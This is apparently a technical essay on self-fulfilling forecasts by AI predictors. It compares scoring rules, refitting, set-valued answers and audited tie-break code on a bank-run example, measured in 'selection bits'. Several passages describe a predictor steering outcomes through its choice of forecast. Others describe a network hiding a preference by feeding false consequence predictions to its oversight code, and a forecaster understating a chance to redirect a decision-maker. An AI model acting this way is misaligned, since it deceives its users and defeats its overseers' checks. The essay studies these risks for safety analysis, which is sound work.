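Several published proposals for scoring or designing a forecaster affect which self-consistent forecast it would announce. None of them gives a count in bits, but they can be compared on the bank run example, where the accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The counts below follow from the bank run's reaction function.

### Convex scores and extreme forecasts

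A forecaster could pick the self-consistent forecast with the highest expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, the middle forecast of 60% can't have a higher expected score than both of its neighbours, 10% and 90%. Suppose a forecaster knows that a bank has either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, and gives the 90% case a probability of 0.625. Its honest forecast is 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.6. Learning which case holds lets it report 10% or 90% instead, which cannot lower its expected score. The expected score of an accurate 60% is therefore no higher than a weighted average of the expected scores of an accurate 10% and an accurate 90%.

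A function that never rises above such averages is called convex. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is the one with the largest or the smallest probability. Convexity doesn't determine which of the two scores higher. In this example, 10% and 90% tie under both the quadratic score and the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. With base-2 logarithms, each has an expected logarithmic score of −0.47, compared with −0.97 for 60%.

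The scoring rule that Oesterheld and colleagues built to make forecasts nearly accurate does break the tie. It uses an exponential function. In a simple version, an accurate forecast p has an expected score of e^(Kp), where the designer chooses K. A forecast p that leads to a true probability f(p) then has an expected score of

e^(Kp) × (1 + K(f(p) − p)).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

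p − f(p) = f′(p)/K.

The error therefore shrinks as K grows. In the bank run example, the slope of f never exceeds 1.245, so K = 125 keeps the error below one percentage point. A newspaper that maximizes this score would print 91.3%, and the chance of a run would be 90.8%. Under the quadratic score, it would print 100%, and the chance of a run would be 94.6%.

The exponential rule makes the forecast more accurate, but the bank still probably fails, because e^(Kp) grows with p and the rule therefore always favours the largest accurate number. If the newspaper forecasts the bank's survival instead, the same rule leads it to print a 90.5% chance of survival, which is almost correct. The bank's chance of survival therefore depends on whether the newspaper is asked to forecast failure or survival.

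A designer could remove the dependence on wording by adding the mirror-image rule, so that an accurate forecast scores e^(Kp) + e^(K(1−p)). This keeps the limit on errors, and accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% tie again. But a newspaper that is allowed to misstate its forecast slightly would still print about 91%. The public's reaction is steeper near 90% than near 10%, so a small overstatement near 90% makes the outcome more predictable.

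Under an exponential score with K = 125, a small error near two thirds is penalized about a billion times as heavily as the same error near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a system trained this way may be much worse at forecasting probabilities near one half, and that nobody could sensibly pay a human forecaster on such a scale. They prove that the stakes vary this steeply under every proper scoring rule with a similar guarantee of accuracy.

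### Refitting and drawing lots

Refitting never compares the scores of 10% and 90%, because it holds the outcome fixed while correcting the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game between two parts of a forecaster. One part chooses the forecast that scores best given the current beliefs about the outcome, and the other sets those beliefs to match the outcome the forecast would bring about. The forecast is self-consistent exactly when the game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither part can improve on its own choice. The bank run has three equilibria, including 60%, and the game doesn't rank them. Whether refitting ends at 10% or 90% depends on where it starts.

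Whether a forecaster treats the outcome as fixed depends on both how it learns and how people score it. Treutlein and Hudson point out that software could instead try forecasts at random, learn the average score that follows each one, and then use the forecast with the highest average, whether or not it is accurate. In the bank run, that forecast is 100% under the quadratic score.

Treutlein and Hudson think a forecaster that treats the outcome as fixed could be safer if the only self-consistent forecast is safe, or if a randomly chosen one probably is. The bank run example meets neither condition. It has three self-consistent forecasts, and picking one at random gives an average 53% chance of a run. Refitting from a uniformly random starting forecast gives 42%.

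Neither refitting nor drawing lots has an ordering of its own, so both are judged here by the ordering that favours the bank's survival. Under equal weights, refitting from a uniform random start averages 0.95 bits and drawing lots averages 0.72. Refitting scores higher because the basin around 10% is wider. Under basin weights, drawing lots scores higher, averaging 0.49 bits to refitting's 0.44, although only the weights have changed.

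### Paying only for accuracy

The expected quadratic score combines a reward for predictable outcomes with a penalty for inaccuracy. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring forecasters only on the penalty, which they call the divergence. The Brier score is a rescaled version of the quadratic score. For a yes-or-no event, its divergence between a forecast p and a true probability q is (p − q)².

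Any accurate forecast has a divergence of zero, however uncertain the event is. In the bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all reach this minimum. Announcing 100% no longer has an advantage, because the true chance is then 94.6%, which gives a divergence of 0.0029.

The difficulty is that whoever pays the forecaster doesn't know q. Boeken and colleagues show that an estimate from repeated outcomes is enough, provided that it is right on average. Their estimate for the Brier score works with as few as two outcomes, and in that case it simplifies to a product. If the newspaper publishes p for two similar banks, and y₁ and y₂ are 1 for a run and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

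(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

When the newspaper prints 90%, the estimate is 0.01 if both banks suffer a run, −0.09 if one does and 0.81 if neither does. If the true chance is also 90%, these cases have probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so the average estimate is exactly zero. The average is also zero for an accurate forecast of 10% or 60%. Individual estimates are noisy, but a forecaster that maximizes only its average score still has no incentive to misreport.

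The calculation assumes that the two banks fail independently, but real bank runs spread. If the banks' outcomes have correlation r, the average divergence estimate for an accurate forecast is r × q(1 − q) instead of zero. With r = 0.5, that is 0.045 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.12 for a forecast of 60%. Since a lower divergence is better, the forecaster again gains from making outcomes predictable. Scoring forecasts this way therefore requires outcomes that are independent once the forecast is public.

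Even when the divergence works as intended, it gives all the accurate forecasts the same score, so it contributes zero selection bits and leaves the choice to the tie-break. The quadratic score ruled out 60% of them.

Boeken and colleagues also consider forecasts that state what will happen under each possible response. If the newspaper's forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, the chance of a run at a given level of withdrawals doesn't depend on what the newspaper prints. Exactly one set of conditional forecasts is then fully correct, even though the simple question has three accurate answers.

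The forecaster can still influence which response occurs. In a traffic example from Boeken and colleagues, jams on Route A are hard to predict. A forecaster announces a terrible jam there, drivers take the more predictable Route B, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false. In a numerical version, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and a decision-maker takes whichever option has the better forecast. Honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster understates the first option's chance as 20%, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.19.

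Boeken and colleagues prove that this kind of problem affects any proper scoring rule under which some outcomes are easier to forecast than others, as Boeken explains in his slides, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (2026). Divergence scoring removes the gain from the false forecast but doesn't penalize it. In the numerical example, a forecaster that lies about the option nobody tries ties with an honest one. Both reports have a divergence of zero because each correctly forecasts the result of the chosen option.

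### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's proposal avoids picking one of the accurate numbers by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. This requires a definition of self-consistency for sets. One could require that after the oracle announces a set, the true probability lies in it. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes this test but is uninformative. In the startup example, where the accurate answers are 10%, 80% and 90%, the sets {10%} and {90%} also pass. They have no member in common, so there is no single smallest acceptable set, and the oracle would still have to choose.

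Heitzig therefore adds a stricter requirement. A founder who reads a set of probabilities may narrow it down, for example by deciding to believe only the lowest number. The answer should remain correct however she narrows it, and it should contain no number that some such reading wouldn't bring about. If f(C) is now the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C, the condition is

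C = {f(D) : D is a subset of C}.

The subsets include the empty set, which stands for no answer. Enlarging C can only add readings, and therefore reactions, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem there is a smallest set that satisfies the equation. Heitzig wants the oracle to report that set as its answer.

One can build the set from below. To do this for the startup, Heitzig assumes that the founder and her investors respond to the midpoint of the announced range, and that a wide range pulls the result towards 40%, the chance of success with no answer. The first steps are as follows:

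1. With no answer, the chance of success is 40%, so 40% belongs in the set.
2. If the founder believes 40%, the chance falls to 31%, so 31% belongs too.
3. If she believes 31% alone, the chance falls to 23%. If she keeps both numbers in mind, it is 27%. The set now contains 23%, 27%, 31% and 40%.

The process continues downwards and fills the range from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points above it up to 40%. The result includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. Refitting from 40% leads down to 10%, and the process never crosses the boundary at 80%. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, it reports 10% to 40%.

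Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, which must include every accurate single number as well as the no-answer value. For the startup, this gives a range of 10% to 90%. Both versions give equivalent answers whether the question is about success or failure, because they depend only on which sets contain which.

In either version the oracle has nothing left to choose, but its answer still affects the startup. Heitzig calculates that announcing the range from 10% to 90% leads to a 41% chance of success, almost the same as giving no answer. The same formula gives 22% for the range from 10% to 40%. Compared with no answer, the narrower range lowers the founder's log-odds of success by 1.21 bits, and the wider one raises them by 0.05. The choice between the two versions therefore changes her chance of success by nearly a factor of two. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision and leaves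 open which version is better.

The result also depends on the no-answer value. If the founder's chance without an answer were 79%, the smallest unbroken range would run from 10% to 79%. If it were 81%, the range would run from 81% to 90%. A small error or a deliberate distortion in the estimate of that value could therefore put the answer on the wrong side of the boundary. The estimate can at least be checked against startups for which the oracle gave no answer, whereas a preference among accurate numbers would leave no error to find.

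For the bank run, the answer would similarly depend on what readers do without a forecast. If they react to ranges without overshooting, the range is 10% to 30% when the chance of a run without a forecast is 30%, and 70% to 90% when that chance is 70%. A newspaper that printed the second range would be warning readers of a probable run, even though it followed a neutral rule.

### Breaking ties by written criteria

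Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the Scaffold, the code around their Predictor. The Predictor has no options to choose between, because it treats each possible release as imposed from outside and makes one estimate of what would follow it.

According to Heitzig, the Scaffold's written, audited criteria could include calibration, the remaining gap between the released number and its predicted consequence, and a preference for the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm.

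In the bank run example, the three candidate forecasts are equally accurate, so only the preference about harm can distinguish them. If the specified harm is a bank run, the Scaffold gives a forecast of 10%. If the question is instead whether the bank will survive, the Scaffold still chooses the same outcome for the bank, because the criterion refers to the event, not the size of the number.

The order of the criteria matters once the estimates contain noise. Suppose the Predictor's estimates after releasing 10%, 60% and 90% are 10.3%, 60.2% and 90.1%. A Scaffold that first looks for the smallest gap would choose 90%, even though its gap is only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points smaller than the others. It would be safer to accept every candidate whose gap is below a fixed limit, then compare the predicted harms.

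Boeken and colleagues describe a payment scheme whose ordering is also explicit. The forecaster receives whatever benefit the reader gets from acting on the forecast, plus a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is smaller than the difference in benefit between any two actions, the forecaster can't gain by talking the reader into a worse one. The scheme requires conditional forecasts and a reader whose interests can be expressed as numbers. A newspaper's thousands of readers, some of whom may have bet against the bank, don't share a single set of interests.

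### The rules side by side

The table gives the selection bits for each rule in the bank run example. If a rule has its own ordering, the count uses it. The figures for refitting and the random draw are averages under the ordering that favours the bank's survival. "Relabelling" means asking whether the bank survives instead of whether there is a run.

| Rule | Announced chance of a run | Where the ordering comes from | Bits, equal weights | Bits, basin weights | Does the pick survive relabelling? |
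|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quadratic score | 10% or 90% | Predictability of the outcome | 0.58 | 0 | Yes, except for the tie-break |
| Highest exponential score | 90% | Size of the number | 1.58 | 1.32 | No, it changes to 10% |
| Refitting from a uniform random start | 10% or 90% | None | 0.95 | 0.44 | Yes, on average |
| Random draw | 10%, 60% or 90% | None | 0.72 | 0.49 | Yes, on average |
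| Lowest divergence | 10%, 60% or 90% | Accuracy, which ties all three | 0 | 0 | Yes, except for the tie-break |
| Smallest self-consistent set | A range | None | No single pick | No single pick | Yes |
| Lowest predicted harm | 10% | Written criteria | 1.58 | 0.74 | Yes |

(For the exponential score, the row ranks the accurate forecasts themselves and ignores the small overstatement.)

Under equal weights, the exponential score and the audited rule both get 1.58 bits, although the first leaves the bank with a 90% chance of a run and the second with 10%. Under basin weights, the exponential score gets more bits than the audited rule, because refitting would have reached the 90% forecast less often than the 10% forecast. A regulator who capped the number of bits to limit steering would therefore forbid both rules together under equal weights, and would forbid the protective audited rule last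 under basin weights. The bits measure how narrow the choice is under an ordering, but not whether that ordering is desirable.

Secrecy doesn't change the bit count either. A neural network with a hidden preference for the bank's survival would print 10% and also score 1.58 bits. The written rule's advantage is that people can read it before anyone uses it, argue about what counts as harm, and change it. If they decided, for instance, that keeping an insolvent bank open for another year would cost depositors more than a run today, the Scaffold would print 90% and still score 1.58 bits.

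A low bit count can also mislead. The quadratic score gets zero bits under basin weights because refitting would have ended at 10% or 90% anyway, and divergence scoring gets zero because it ranks all the self-fulfilling forecasts equally. But under either score, a programmer's choice of search order can change the chance of a run by 80 percentage points, so an auditor who finds zero bits in the scoring rule still has to find out what breaks the tie.

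## Does a measured number of bits make the predictor an optimizer?

A newspaper that prints 10% in the bank run example scores 1.58 bits under an ordering that favours the bank. It gets this score whether its software prefers safe banks or just prints the smallest number available. To conclude from such scores that a predictor steers events, one needs four premises:

1. Questions that matter have several self-consistent forecasts.
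2. The question and the evidence do not determine which of them the predictor reports.
3. The reports rank higher, in an ordering fixed beforehand, than chance or a simple convention would put them.
4. The result persists when someone changes the starting forecast, the public's reaction or the wording.

If all four are true, the predictor steers outcomes towards the top of that ordering. Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, but several authors dispute parts of it.

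### Do important questions have several accurate answers?

Some forecasts make the event they predict less likely. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely such forecasts are from a recognized oracle with a large influence on the market. If a higher forecast always makes the event less likely, f(p) falls as p rises, and so does f(p) − p, which can therefore equal zero only once. A continuous f of this kind has exactly one self-consistent forecast and leaves zero selection bits, however influential the oracle is.

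*Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses the stock market to illustrate the opposite worry, that a highly trusted oracle could make its own forecasts come true. Markets probably contain both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. News that a share is a bargain attracts buyers until it is no longer a bargain, while a forecast of panic selling can start the selling. Someone therefore has to check the premise separately for each question.

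In his 2019 post *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong grants that most real self-fulfilling forecasts, notably in politics, only give a small nudge to situations that could have gone several ways anyway. This probably makes questions open to such forecasts less common, but people especially want forecasts of close elections and shaky banks, where a small nudge can decide the result.

### Does the evidence settle which answer comes out?

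Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to have a training objective with a single best solution. In the bank run, that solution is the whole curve f, which gives one correct estimate for each number the newspaper might print. Three points on the curve satisfy f(p) = p, but the curve doesn't determine which of them to publish.

Another response is to build a predictor that has no model of itself, so that it can't look for fixed points. But the online post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how two such predictors could reach a fixed point together if each kept receiving the other's forecasts.

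The post also describes a predictor that simulates itself. The simulated copy simulates another, and so on, until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy one level up forecasts what happens after a crash, the next forecasts how people respond to that forecast, and each level comes a step closer to a fixed point. In the bank run example, the forecasts would follow the same path as in refitting. They would move down towards 10% if a crash of the innermost copy led to a 50% chance of a run, and up towards 90% if it led to a 70% chance.

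In that case, the evidence and the predictor's method together determine the report. What would happen without a forecast fixes the starting point, but software that solved f(p) = p directly could output 60% from the same evidence.

The post proposes that users instead ask first what will happen if everyone ignores the forecasts of this predictor and any similar one, and then what will happen if they take a particular action. Each question should have only one answer, so there would be no set of forecasts to choose from. A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that asking about a world without the prediction works only if people who find themselves in that world don't act too strangely.

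### Do the reports beat chance, and does the pattern last?

The 20-question test checks the third premise, and changing the start, the readers and the labels checks the fourth. No published record seems to show a forecaster passing both, so the conclusion remains hypothetical for existing systems.

A harder objection is that code with a written rule to publish the least harmful forecast would pass. It would protect the bank every time, even if the neural network behind it had no preference. The four premises would then correctly show that the system as a whole steers, as its designers intended.

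Testers could look for the source of the steering by keeping the network and replacing the rule with a random choice. If the code still selects safe forecasts more often than unsafe ones, the network may be the source. It could omit unsafe candidates from the list, or output false predictions of their consequences so that the code rejects them.

### How much one answer can carry

Choosing among k equally weighted forecasts gives at most log₂ k bits. This limit applies to each answer, and the bits from independent questions add up. Thirty independent questions with two candidate forecasts each can therefore give up to 30 bits. A newspaper that picked each forecast at random would match a given set of 30 answers about once in 1.07 billion tries.

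A single detailed forecast can carry as many bits. Suppose the newspaper prints a page that rates each of 30 banks by its chance of a run, and depositors read only their own bank's rating. A bank's chance of a run is 10% if its rating is below 50%, and 60% otherwise. Each rating is then self-consistent at either 10% or 60%, so the page has 2³⁰ self-consistent versions, and choosing one carries 30 bits. The limit is still log₂ k, but each added bank doubles k.

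This depends on the ratings being separate. If depositors instead react to the average rating on the page, only two versions are self-consistent, one with every bank at 10% and one with every bank at 60%. In both cases the newspaper can choose between 3 expected runs and 18, but picking the safest version counts as 30 bits when the ratings are separate and one bit when depositors react to the average.

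The format of the answer sets a further limit. A whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it can carry at most 6.66 bits, however people react to it. A 14-digit figure could carry up to 46.5 bits.

### Can knowledge raise the limit?

A predictor that knows more about its readers can steer them better, which raises the question of whether enough knowledge would let it exceed the limit of log₂ k. Wentworth, in *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?*, conjectured that each observed bit adds at most one bit of optimization. He measures optimization without a baseline, by giving an agent a randomly chosen goal and counting how many bits the outcome of its actions reveals about that goal.

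In his simplest case, the outcome is 0 if the action matches a hidden coin toss and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent can't see the coin, the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. If it can see the coin, it can choose the outcome, so observing one bit has added one bit of optimization.

Similarly, suppose that in the bank run example an editor tosses a coin to decide whether to print the forecaster's number as the chance of a run or the chance of survival. Both 10% and 90% are self-consistent under either heading. A forecaster that doesn't know the heading can be accurate, but whichever number it picks, the chance of a run averages 50%. If it knows the heading, it can make that chance 10% or 90%. On Wentworth's measure, observing the heading, which is one bit, adds only 0.53 bits because the outcome is still partly random.

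Wentworth then found that his conjecture was false. In the counterexample, a channel can carry a million bits, but a message gets through only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who knows it gets a million. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) answers Wentworth's question with "arbitrarily many".

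The password example still obeys the limit of log₂ k. The sender's goal affects the outcome only through the message, and the sender's observations are independent of the goal, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than the choice of message can carry. The sender achieves a million bits because the message is a million bits long. A forecaster choosing among three numbers is limited to 1.58 bits, even if it has complete information about its readers. To limit steering, it therefore makes sense to consider the number of candidates as well as the predictor's information.

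### Few bits, large consequences

Armstrong's main argument is that a self-confirming prediction can be very far from what would have happened without it. He imagines a donor who has written you a cheque for £1 million and, before handing it over, asks you to predict the gift. The donor then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than you predicted, down to £0. The only accurate prediction is £0, and you get nothing. If the donor instead writes a cheque for £1 more than you predicted, up to £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million.

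Both cases have zero selection bits because only one forecast is self-consistent. But insisting on an accurate prediction cost you £1 million in one case and gained you £1 million in the other. The size of the original cheque doesn't affect the result, and the donor could add or subtract a penny instead of a pound with the same effect.

Allowing small errors doesn't solve the problem. If a prediction only has to be within £1 of the gift, every whole number of pounds from 0 to 2 million qualifies. The available selection bits rise from 0 to log₂ 2,000,001 ≈ 20.9, although the donor behaves as before.

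Armstrong admits that such donors are implausible, and that people usually have a fairly fixed sum in mind. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. The owner of a million-dollar company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner expects disaster and closes the company, which makes the answer true. If it answers $10 million, the owner puts everything into the one risky project that could earn that much, and the project succeeds. If a forecast of $100,000 would also come true, there are three self-fulfilling forecasts, and the best again scores 1.58 bits.

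In his strangest example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, the digits spell SUPERINT when each number is replaced with its letter of the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that amount. To make this prediction, the AI only has to work out that the figure would come true, so it need not be malicious.

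A commenter doubted that a predictor trained on past data could discover answers like this. Armstrong thinks it might learn to do so gradually, by giving the most self-confirming of many ordinary forecasts and learning from how people react. This is more believable than a sudden discovery, but it only works if the predictor learns from the effects of its own published forecasts.

### Selection and control

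In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process, though he doesn't claim to have a formal definition of either. A selection process searches through candidates for one that scores well, while a control process, such as a thermostat, acts on the world as it goes along. *Control vs Selection*, a later post by another writer, compares two ways of finding a target, using the examples of a heat-seeking missile that keeps steering towards more heat and a person who can teleport anywhere and back, and so could visit many places before settling on one.

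Picking among self-consistent forecasts resembles selection, because the software tries all three numbers in its model of the readers and publishes only the one it chooses. Refitting in public is closer to control, because each revised forecast changes what real depositors do and the newspaper can't take it back. A predictor that anticipates its own revisions is harder to classify. It works inside a model, like a selection process, but it follows a single sequence of revisions and never compares the forecasts it could end on.

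Demski quotes a definition from research on mesa-optimizers, which are learned systems that themselves optimize. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though it keeps water in the bottle. Code that compares predicted harms does qualify. A network that had learned to output 10% for every fragile bank would not, although it would score the same 1.58 bits. A bit count therefore can't show that a predictor is an optimizer in this sense. Together with the four premises, it can still show that the announcements steer outcomes, and the depositors' money depends on those announcements.

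### The argument that steering won't arise by accident

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues make the best case that a suitably trained predictor would not steer outcomes. They grant that it is difficult to be sure of a system's intentions, but say intention can be recognized statistically when a system reliably produces an outcome it would almost never reach without aiming for it. A system needs guidance to find such an outcome, and their training method does not provide it.

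They limit the argument to harms that need many coordinated errors, such as a system's escape from human oversight. The predictor would have to judge a long series of dangerous steps to be safe, and those errors would have to fit together. Very few untrained predictors with random settings would make such a pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that the pattern stays rare even among predictors with the same loss, meaning the same overall distance from the correct probabilities. Training on fixed data rewards a smaller loss but takes no account of what happens after publication, so it has no direct reason to favour the dangerous few. They summarize the argument in a bound:

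probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Geometry helps explain why R might be small. Suppose a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and ten of those dimensions matter for the harm. Those ten contain 1% of the squared error on average. The chance that they contain 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹, according to a formula in the paper.

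The paper also describes a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies for each, or 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. That is about 66,400 bits, compared with 30 for the page of bank ratings, and nearly all of them would have to arise by accident in training.

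The baseline is the set of untrained predictors at one level of loss. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues call the one-in-100 figure illustrative, but the tiny share depends on the errors being independent. If all 10,000 errors came from a single misunderstanding, such as not counting slow psychological damage as harm, and one predictor in 100 had it, the share would be one in 100, or 6.64 bits. We should expect shared errors in systems that learn general rules and apply them to many similar cases.

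Bengio and colleagues expect such a misunderstanding to conflict with paraphrases and logical implications that their training also checks. This seems plausible for a crude mistake, but less so for a consistent one. They also say the argument would be weaker if dangerous errors lay in directions in which predictors can vary widely with little effect on their loss.

The bound is also of little use if C is large, and the theorem requires only that C be finite. A developer who compared versions by how well their published forecasts worked out, and kept the best one, would supply the reward that training is supposed to lack. C and R can't be computed directly in practice. Testers could search for dangerous predictors within a narrow range of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

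The argument has a more basic limit for self-consistent forecasts. It relies on counting departures from the correct probabilities, and a newspaper that chooses 90% over 10% in the bank run doesn't depart from them. The result isn't rare either, since a random pick lands on 90% one time in three. Rarity therefore gives no protection when a single bit decides the outcome. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms that chance could easily produce, and they leave the choice among fixed points to audited code.

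Rarity does matter over 30 questions, because chance is unlikely to produce a given pattern of choices. But the rule "always print the smallest number" determines all 30 choices, and presumably far more than one in a billion possible programs follow a rule that simple.

Bengio and colleagues also want training to treat equally likely futures alike. They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. It moves right with whatever probability between 25% and 75% the predictor announces, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. If the predictor treats mirror-image positions alike, a bias to the right at position 3 requires an equal bias to the left at position −3, so the predictor can't drive the marker to position 5 from every position.

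But as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the predictor can drive the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. Suppose the marker starts at zero, and whenever it is away from zero, the predictor announces a 75% chance of a step back. After 100 steps the marker is at zero about 67% of the time, compared with 8% if the predictor always announces 50%. Against that baseline, ending at zero counts as 3.65 bits, even though every forecast was accurate. The symmetry gives even less protection in the bank run, because a run and a quiet week are not interchangeable, and a predictor could favour either without breaking the symmetry.
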